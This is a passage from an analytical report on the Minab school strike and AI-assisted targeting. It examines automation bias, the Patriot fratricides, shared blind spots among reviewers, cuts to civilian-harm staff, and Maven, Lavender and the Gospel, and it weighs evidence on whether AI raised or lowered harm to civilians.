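Other differences suggest that targeting staff would make fewer errors than the participants did. Analysts have training, usually have more than ten seconds and know that people may die if they are wrong. Lawyers and commanders also review their work. However, neither aircraft experiment used a language model. Participants received only a verdict of friend or enemy, whereas a language model can support a wrong answer with fluent reasons. The experiments show that automation bias is real and can be large, but the 41 and 65 percent figures are not estimates of how often targeting staff make these errors.

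Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation's role. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who set the procedures, not with an operator's bias. The US Army had trained its Patriot missile crews to trust their system in much this way before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

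Patriot is an air defence system that detects objects with radar, classifies them and fires missiles to intercept them. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but they got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. MIT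 Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the two men they killed as Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British inquiry's report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot crews had learned in training to act fast, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited.

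This looks like a typical commission error, except that the crew had little to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They also hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of identification query. The software's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

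Commanders reacted by keeping the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. The second shootdown happened with this safeguard in place. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched for a target with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Nathan White, who was killed.

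An officer did give an order before that launch, but did not realise that it amounted to permission to fire. This is the closer parallel to Minab. If the Minab reporting is right, the people in charge in both cases misunderstood what their software would do, and a safeguard that depended on that understanding failed.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never included the warnings. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training because it trusted a system that seemed to have performed well. Hawley concluded that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice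 a fully automated one.

Hawley had warned about these risks in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view. It said the operating protocol was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software, an arrangement designed for heavy missile attacks. The war involved only nine ballistic missile engagements, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, a friendly aircraft was likely to be misclassified eventually, even if such errors were very rare. The board also blamed unreliable identification equipment and poor links between air defence units, so misplaced trust was one cause among several.

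Patriot crews had about a minute to decide, and if the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Planners of a deliberate strike on a fixed building have more time, and checking the target again does not put them in that kind of danger.

### When two checks are really one

Targeting procedures rely on several people reviewing the same target, which works well if they judge it independently. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Central Command. Suppose a staff has 1,000 targets and 1 percent rest on stale records, so 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad targets lets one through on average. If a second reviewer is just as good and works independently, each bad target has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of passing both. On average, 0.1 bad targets then get through, or one in every ten campaigns of this size.

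The second reviewer is valuable because their check is independent of the first reviewer's. If both people read only the same stale record, neither can notice the error, and all 10 bad targets can pass. Real cases usually fall between full independence and full dependence. If *n* reviewers all depend on the same stale record for a share *c* of the bad targets, the expected number of bad targets that pass is 10 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1ⁿ].

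| Reviewers | Share of bad targets with a common stale source | Bad targets that pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 100% | 10 |

If the reviewers share a blind spot on one bad target in ten, the number they all miss rises about elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.09. A third reviewer barely helps, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones no reviewer can see. A long chain of approvals can therefore look much safer than it is if everyone in it works from the same target package.

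A software platform that draws on the same database as the analysts also adds little protection against an old entry, unless it compares the entry with something independent, such as a recent image. Checks can fail together even without a shared source of error. In Skitka's study of student pairs, both students could see accurate gauges, yet they missed as much as students working alone.

### How long a reviewer has

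Independent checking takes time. If 20 reviewers worked for 24 hours without a break on the same 1,000 targets, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes, or 28.8 minutes per target. If each worked a 12-hour shift, that would fall to 14.4 minutes. If two people then reviewed each target separately, each would have 7.2 minutes to read the package, compare old and new images and look for signs that the building had changed use. With that little time, accepting an unflagged record is tempting even for someone who knows about automation bias.

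The advocacy group ARI argues that short decision windows and automation bias turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. Its argument mainly concerns weapons that can attack on their own under human supervision, whose operators may have only seconds to decide. The argument fits dynamic targets better than deliberate ones, because staffs can prepare most deliberate targets long before a war begins. If the same 20 people had worked eight-hour days for 30 days beforehand, they would have had 288 minutes, or nearly five hours, per target. Staffs have much less time for targets they add late and for checking one last time whether an old file is still correct.

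## Was AI a cause of the strike, or were old data and thin staffing to blame?

Bloomberg's sources named overreliance on AI as one of four contributing factors. Evidence of human error is not evidence against a role for AI, although much of the public argument treats it that way. A factor usually counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and several factors can meet that test at once. If a driver with worn brakes looks away and hits someone, either good brakes or attention to the road might have prevented the crash.

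### The case for human error

Former officials and others who spoke to Semafor in March traced the mistake to work that people do long before a war. Thousands of staff gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists against possible enemies. The Minab compound was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. By this account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not with a naval base that has stood in the same place for years.

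People also make the last check, reviewing the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have computer vision software compare images of the site pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. The software would have looked for new walls and doors only after a person became suspicious.

Semafor calls this an error that AI would be unlikely to make, because even an internet search could have turned up the school. If so, staff used AI too little, but that is compatible with overreliance. They may have counted on the platform to catch problems in the file and therefore never run the tool that could have caught them.

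The New York Times (2026) suggests that the record went stale because the DIA had long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Trump then made the navy a top target of the war, so staff suddenly needed records that had been a low priority.

In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, also considers flawed intelligence a more likely cause than software. But he warns that a model's recommendations can look so certain that reviewers accept them without testing them. Three months later, Bloomberg's sources described a similar problem at Central Command.

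David Petraeus makes the simplest version of the argument, that a human made the final decision, although EconoTimes reports that he also said AI had helped with targeting. Petraeus, who led Central Command years before Project Maven began, was giving his own assessment. Hardly anyone disagrees with him, since Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. This establishes who approved the strike, but not what that person believed about the file. A commander who signs a list makes a human decision even if everyone below assumed the platform had checked it.

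### The case against the institution

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets, whatever software it uses. She attributes two earlier mistakes to confirmation bias, the habit of reading unclear evidence as support for what one already believes. In October 2015 a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and in August 2021 another killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents traced half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

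These cases prove that the military can make this kind of mistake without AI, but they don't show that AI played no part in the Minab strike. They are also loose parallels, because the people involved misread ambiguous information about the target, whereas the Minab planners apparently trusted an old label. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer parallel.

Crootof also blames automation bias for the Vincennes shootdown, saying the ship's system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter jet. Kahn and colleagues dispute this, saying the system had identified the plane correctly and the crew overrode it. The two accounts support opposite lessons, so the case is weak evidence for either.

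Crootof does not rule out AI as a contributing cause, because she thinks it can spread bad data faster and add overconfidence. Her main complaint is that the Pentagon scrapped a programme for preventing this kind of mistake.

### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The programme is called civilian harm mitigation and response, and its staff work to prevent, investigate and answer for harm to civilians. The Pentagon published its plan for the programme in August 2022 and the following year set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Army runs, to train and advise the commands.

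The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) takes its figures for the Center from an unreleased Pentagon report. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, written by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that the programme had more than 160 people at the end of 2024 and about a tenth of that after the cuts. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a team of three at Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive counterterrorism missions. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Luján's office (2026) says that the Pentagon eliminated the command's entire civilian harm office and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets.

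| Office | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon | more than 160 | about 16 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| US Central Command | 10 | 1 |
| Joint Special Operations Command | 3 | 0 |

The cuts began about a year before the strike. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials received an order on the administration's first day to submit plans for closing the Center. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly shrinking the Center in February 2025. An official at one command said the command had shed most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March. On 29 May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. By April 2026 most of the staff had gone, and Hegseth had still not announced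 a decision on the proposals.

Some of these people did work that bears directly on Minab. OPB reports that they helped commanders plan strikes, checked that targets were military sites and helped draw up no-strike lists. The programme also paid for red teams, groups that argue against a plan's assumptions, partly to prevent mistaken identification. The Army reopened its red-team school in 2023 but later stopped funding the instructors.

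Admiral Cooper defended the reduction at a Senate hearing, according to the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. He agreed that his team had shrunk from ten people to one, but said that the other nine now worked elsewhere in the command and that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people were involved in reducing risk to civilians. If so, the loss is smaller than the table suggests. But Kelly asked twice what the nine had done in their old jobs, and Cooper answered only in general terms, so it is hard to tell whether anyone took over their work. Allam reports that critics of the programme had similarly argued before the war that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

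The programme was also unfinished when the cuts came. The DoD Inspector General found slow hiring, vague guidance and poor tracking of progress. Only three of ten commands could show that they had even partly included civilian surroundings in their operational or contingency plans. Any comparison between Minab and what a full staff would have done therefore relies partly on plans that had not yet been carried out.

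### Three claims about AI

People who say that AI caused the strike may mean that AI chose the target, that it failed to flag the error, or that staff relied on it to flag the error. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. Semafor, Crootof and Fecteau published before Bloomberg's September report, so they could not consider its account of what staff expected from Maven.

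The evidence that AI chose the school is thin. It rests on EconoTimes's second-hand account of Bloomberg's investigation, while Semafor's sources say the compound was on a list that people had built. The two reports may be compatible, because software that ranks an existing list can be said to "recommend" the targets near the top. If Maven did this, people chose the school and Maven influenced when to strike it.

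Hardly anyone disputes that Maven gave no warning, but this was a software failure only if Palantir had built Maven to check old records.

Bloomberg's sources claimed that staff relied on Maven to flag the error, though nobody has said publicly which check anyone skipped. Klare notes that critics were already blaming overreliance after the media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, but the damage can't be used to determine why staff picked a site.

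The claim has a plausible mechanism. When vetting a list took hours, analysts had to work through each file, and one of them might have opened a recent image. If a platform cuts the job to minutes, that incidental checking can disappear even if no rule changes. People who believe the software checks for outdated records will not see this as a loss.

### Would the strike have happened anyway?

If the military had gone to war with the same data but without Maven, the building would still have had a military code, and the search for protected sites would still have missed it. Trump's emphasis on the navy made the base an obvious target. US missiles would quite likely have hit the building at some point.

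It is less certain that they would have killed the children, because that depended on the timing. About an hour before the missiles struck, state media announced that schools were closing, so the classrooms would probably have been empty a day later. If Maven allowed the military to hit far more targets on the first day than it otherwise could have, then without Maven the strike on Minab might have come after the pupils had gone. But planners with a shorter target list might still have put the base near the top, and estimates of how much Maven sped up the strikes differ widely.

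Even with Maven in use, a full civilian-protection staff would have had a good chance of finding the school. Former members of the programme told Allam that their work on Iran would have started months earlier, when orders to plan a campaign probably went out, and that they would have mapped civilian buildings and updated the no-strike list. By Allam's account, the school had been marked on maps since at least 2013. EconoTimes, again citing Bloomberg, reports that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

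A larger staff might also have improved the software. The Intercept reports that the Center used Maven to develop a tool that shows field commands more of the civilian surroundings. A separate AI assistant from the Center cut the time for civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise, but that figure does not measure accuracy.

There are good reasons to doubt that full staffing alone would have saved the school. The wrong label went uncorrected while the team at Central Command was at full strength, though the team may have had no reason to look at Minab then. The number of staff may not have been the main constraint either. If a map search takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, about four weeks' work for one person or two days' work for ten. Even the one remaining specialist could have checked the first day's targets, given a month's notice, access to the list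 and no other duties. Authority also mattered. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. Most of the people making the staffing argument worked in the programme, and one of the most prominent, Wes Bryant, lost his job there, so they have reason to rate its value highly.

Linking the analyst's 2019 note to the target database would have been the most reliable safeguard if the link had changed the building's code. A school code would have put the building on the no-strike list, and the comparison of the two lists would then have exposed the conflict, with or without Maven and regardless of staff size. A link that only attached a comment to the record would have helped less, because someone would have had to open the comment and act on it, and staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the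 entry. Maven might have been useful here, because it is best at bringing scattered records together.

None of these tests isolates overreliance, which would require changing only what people believed about Maven while keeping the data, staff and software the same. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers who know the platform doesn't check old records miss 50 of every 100 stale targets, and reviewers who think it does miss 80. The mistaken belief would then account for 30 of the 80 misses. It would be a serious cause of error across the campaign, but any single miss would probably have happened without it. Nobody has published either rate for Central Command, so the inquiry could be right that overreliance contributed and still be unable to determine whether the Minab strike would have happened without it.

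The old label is the best-supported cause, because every account depends on it, and the unshared note is second. The cuts and the misplaced trust in Maven each plausibly removed a chance to catch the error. They may also have made each other worse, since a staff with fewer people to check for errors has more reason to hope the software will catch them.

### Where a finding of overreliance puts the blame

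Such a finding tends to shift public blame onto software, as in the headlines that the Pentagon blames AI. That suits the officials who cut the staff and set the pace of the campaign, because a faulty product has a technical fix. Crootof warned in April that blaming the technology would be tempting and wrong. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This may help, but staff could also come to trust the new checks too much.

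Within the military, blame can fall on junior users instead. "Overreliance" describes an analyst's conduct, and disciplining an analyst is easier than revisiting a budget. AI companies also have a reason to blame users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that "a human made that final call, not Claude", but admitted that he did not know whether or how the military had used the model to select targets in Iran. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accuses him of shifting blame to the military.

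Analysts did not decide how many targets to strike on the first day, how many colleagues would review those targets, or what they were taught about Maven. The proposed reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown led to a similar dispute.

How to divide the blame fairly depends on what staff knew about Maven and how much time they had to check the records, and the Pentagon has published neither. If commanders or trainers had told staff that Maven caught outdated records, the fault lies mainly with those who told them. If staff knew that Maven didn't and had time to check for themselves, it is fairer to blame the individuals. If they knew but had no time, the problem was the pace of the campaign rather than overreliance.

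## Has AI-assisted targeting raised or lowered harm to civilians elsewhere?

The Minab strike alone can't show whether AI makes attacks more or less dangerous for civilians. That requires comparing many strikes, and the result can depend on whether one counts civilian deaths per strike or in total. Software that helps staff avoid mistakes could lower civilian deaths per strike but still raise the total if it also lets a military hit far more targets. If AI halved deaths per strike and tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by 50 percent.

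### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The arrival date comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, which reports that the computer vision models reached Baledogle Airbase, used by US special forces, in December 2017. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Afghanistan.

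Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The deaths per strike and the changes in this table are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
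| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike.

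The higher toll per strike may also be due to chance. The shares in the last row correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, and a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The rules for strikes changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Looser rules could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without any new software.

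The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under strict rules with strikes under loose ones. Splitting that period at March 2017 would make a better test, although the samples would be even smaller. If harm had already risen by December, the rules would be the more likely explanation, whereas a rise only after that would give more reason to suspect Maven.

Maven may also have caused some of the additional strikes in Somalia, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. If it did, adjusting for the number of strikes would hide part of the software's effect, whereas the adjustment would be right if the looser rules produced those strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't tell whether Maven or the rules caused the increase.

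Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample. The headline on The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it as a claim about cause. Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is fair, but the same data can't rule out that more civilians would have died without it.

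The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the campaign, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, whereas US forces had confirmed five. The two minimum counts in the new analysis total 104 deaths over four years, more than the archived minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so Airwars has probably added cases or counted weaker allegations this time. The comparison between the two periods is still valid if Airwars applied the same standard to both.

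### The car at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press.

Manson's book revealed that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Shabibi links this detection to the labourers' car. The ground commander called in an attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who told the story to the US broadcaster NPR. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

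Maven detected a vehicle that was really there, so the usual accuracy test would count this as a success. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the mistake was treating the car as a threat, and people made that judgement. But without the detection, the car might have driven on unnoticed. Better detection can therefore increase harm if the people who receive the alerts are no better at working out who is inside. Barisha is a single case, and nobody has published what the commander saw or believed before calling in the attack.

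### The strikes of February 2024

The United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, after a drone attack in Jordan killed three US service members. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called her statement the strongest known confirmation that the US military used computer vision to find targets that it then attacked.

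Moore said that Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. In exercises in late 2023, Central Command had also tried an AI tool that recommended weapons and an order of attack, but it "frequently fell short" of humans. Moore was confident that people would catch errors because "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That is plausible when software mislabels a picture of a rocket launcher, but much less so when a record is out of date.

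In a review released in the summer of 2025, the Pentagon accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, identifies the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. His family said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when a missile or bomb hit it. The Pentagon sent them a letter of condolence that did not explain the circumstances.

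When the reporters asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", but then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If that is true, the investigation's finding is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets, so a typical investigation would probably have missed any use of AI.

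Proof that Maven found the car would not show that a software error caused al-Rawi's death. He was a bystander, so the error may have been in the estimate of who was near the target, and Moore did not say that Maven helped with that estimate.

The death toll from these strikes also shows how misleading it can be to compare campaigns. Reports put the dead at up to three civilians and five medical workers from an Iraqi paramilitary force, or about 0.09 people per strike, compared with 0.52 in Somalia after Maven's arrival. The military had Maven in both places, but a planned attack on seven militia facilities differs from a long drone campaign in too many ways to attribute the gap to the software.

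### How accurate is the object detection?

The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times, citing that data, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also caused problems.

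Models often do worse in places unlike those in their training data. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle rather than yellow ground. Manson reports that first-generation Maven models scored below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. It isn't clear whether those figures apply to Somalia, where the models had plenty of local footage to learn from.

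Low accuracy is most dangerous when the software also reports high confidence. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting system that was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. An analyst who used that score to decide which detections to check would have checked the wrong ones.

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error. Missing a launcher lets an enemy weapon survive, while labelling a farm truck as a launcher can get the driver killed. Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and a model finds 84 of the launchers but mislabels 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles. It classifies almost 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but it flags 99 harmless vehicles along with the 84 launchers, so more than half of its alerts are wrong. Civilians'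 safety then depends on the people who review the alerts. The 60 and 84 percent figures compare machines and humans working separately, but the error rate of the two working together would be more useful.

These numbers are probably out of date, since computer vision has improved quickly. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since its exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it cites wider use of newer features as evidence and gives no accuracy rate.

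More recent figures mostly measure speed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also said the ability to cross-check was eroding as the pace rose. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a larger gain. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

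Four hours for 1,000 strikes is 14.4 seconds per strike, which would leave no time to discover that a target had not been verified. But Sankar was talking about planning and insisted that AI does not pick the targets, so other people may have spent much longer verifying them beforehand.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military has used AI to find targets on a much larger scale. Airwars describes two systems. The Gospel uses machine learning to propose targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas.

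An Israeli intelligence source said they spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. +972 Magazine, the Israeli outlet that first reported on Lavender in April 2024, cited sources who put the system's error rate at about 10 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it had only a loose connection to militants or none at all, and a 20-second review left very little time to identify them.

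The Israeli military disputed this account. In 2024 it denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. It has also said human analysts make the final decision on targets and that those decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. These statements do little to resolve the dispute, because an analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds has also made the final decision. But the claims about review time and errors come from anonymous members of the military, and one officer's habits may not have been typical.

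According to a later Washington Post investigation, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the Israeli military used AI to generate new targets and keep up the pace of strikes after it had run through a list of Hamas targets compiled over years before the war. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilians it would accept killing in an attack on a high-level Hamas operative from one to 15.

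As in Somalia, the effect of AI in Gaza is therefore hard to measure, because the rules loosened while the software was in use. A higher limit on civilian deaths would have raised the toll even with a perfectly accurate target list. The Post's findings do suggest that AI increased the harm in one way, by supplying new targets without which the military might have had to slow down.

### The case that AI can protect civilians

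Supporters of AI targeting tools reasonably argue that they could reduce harm to civilians. Misidentification has caused much of the civilian harm in past US wars, often because someone lacked or overlooked information that another part of the military had. Software can search far more material than an analyst can, including aid workers' reports, videos and social media posts that nobody has time to review during a campaign.

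Palantir demonstrated one such tool, the Collateral Concern Check, at a Washington trade show in 2025. The user sets a distance from the proposed target, and the software searches the user's chosen data sets for schools, hospitals and homes within that distance. It always searches the no-strike list too. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir sees value in adding other sources, such as mobile phone locations and recent photographs. Another Palantir application, Target Workbench, can use AI to detect civilians passing through an area, and the user can accept or reject each detection.

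This type of check is well suited to catching an error like the one at Minab, but only if the user has added a map or another source that shows a school that is not on the no-strike list. Otherwise the search will find nothing, which may lead the user to make an omission error.

Lauren Spink, a researcher at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, thinks AI could improve militaries' record on civilian harm, for example by modelling how a weapon will damage a power station or water system, given local terrain and building materials. Spink's view is useful support for the optimistic case because the center campaigns to reduce civilian casualties and has nothing to sell. Spink also sees "a tension" between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to understand who lives around a target.

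David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, also welcomes the tools, but he argues that policy, not a lack of technology, mostly held planners back in Afghanistan. He recalls that restrictive rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Planners told him that in 2015 approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Faster checks could save lives if they gave commanders that certainty sooner, but more civilians could die if commanders used the time saved to strike more targets.

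Deptula also doubts that such tools would be useful in a war with China, where staffs might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and where he expects fewer civilians around the most important targets. A Pentagon official disagreed about the risk, telling the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians in much greater danger. If Deptula is right about how commanders would behave, they would stop using the protective tools in the kind of fast, large campaign for which the military values Maven most.

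Another retired general, Houston Cantwell, recalled flying an F-16 over a US convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when the convoy came under fire from inside a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because the fire was doing little damage and civilians were nearby. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Better information might have helped Cantwell decide, but protecting the civilians also took time and a willingness to wait.

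TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now uses civilian protection to help sell its software. In response to the Somalia analysis, a spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Neither that statement nor the trade-show demonstration included figures on civilian casualties. The argument that AI can reduce harm therefore rests on a believable mechanism and expert opinion, while the evidence that it has increased harm consists of individual cases and a before-and-after comparison with serious confounders.

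### What a fair comparison would need

The first requirement is a record of whether staff used AI in each strike and at which step. Central Command could not provide this for a single strike in 2024, but keeping such records should be feasible. According to Airwars, the NGA already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. If the notice stayed with the target package, investigators could see which strikes had relied on those products.

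They would also need reliable counts of civilian harm, from the military and from outside groups. The Pentagon can produce them when Congress requires it to. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official report on deaths in Yemen in 2025 that followed such a mandate. Somalia has the best-known before-and-after data, but official data there is declining as the bombing intensifies. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database while cutting its civilian-protection staff.

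Counting only completed strikes would understate the software's benefit to civilians. If an AI tool finds a clinic next to a target and the commander cancels the attack, the people saved will not appear in any casualty figures. Researchers would also need the rejected target packages, the reason for each rejection, and the time staff spent on review.

Researchers would also need a comparison group of strikes on similar targets, under the same rules, without AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, with the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm, they would need about 680 strikes in each group. Airwars had 64 in one group and 153 in the other. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 strikes in the Iran campaign, which leaves very few to compare them with.

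## What does the law require of the people who approve an AI-assisted strike?

The law of war applies to each attack separately, so a good record across a campaign does not excuse a particular strike. Lawfire's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), which is sympathetic to the US military, points out that attention has focused on one of the thousands of US strikes in Iran. The legal questions about that strike are what the people who approved it knew at the time and whether they did enough to find out what the building was.

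### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The Minab building's use in 2012 therefore does not settle its status in 2026. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that the naval base was a lawful target and the school was not, however confident the planners were in its old label.

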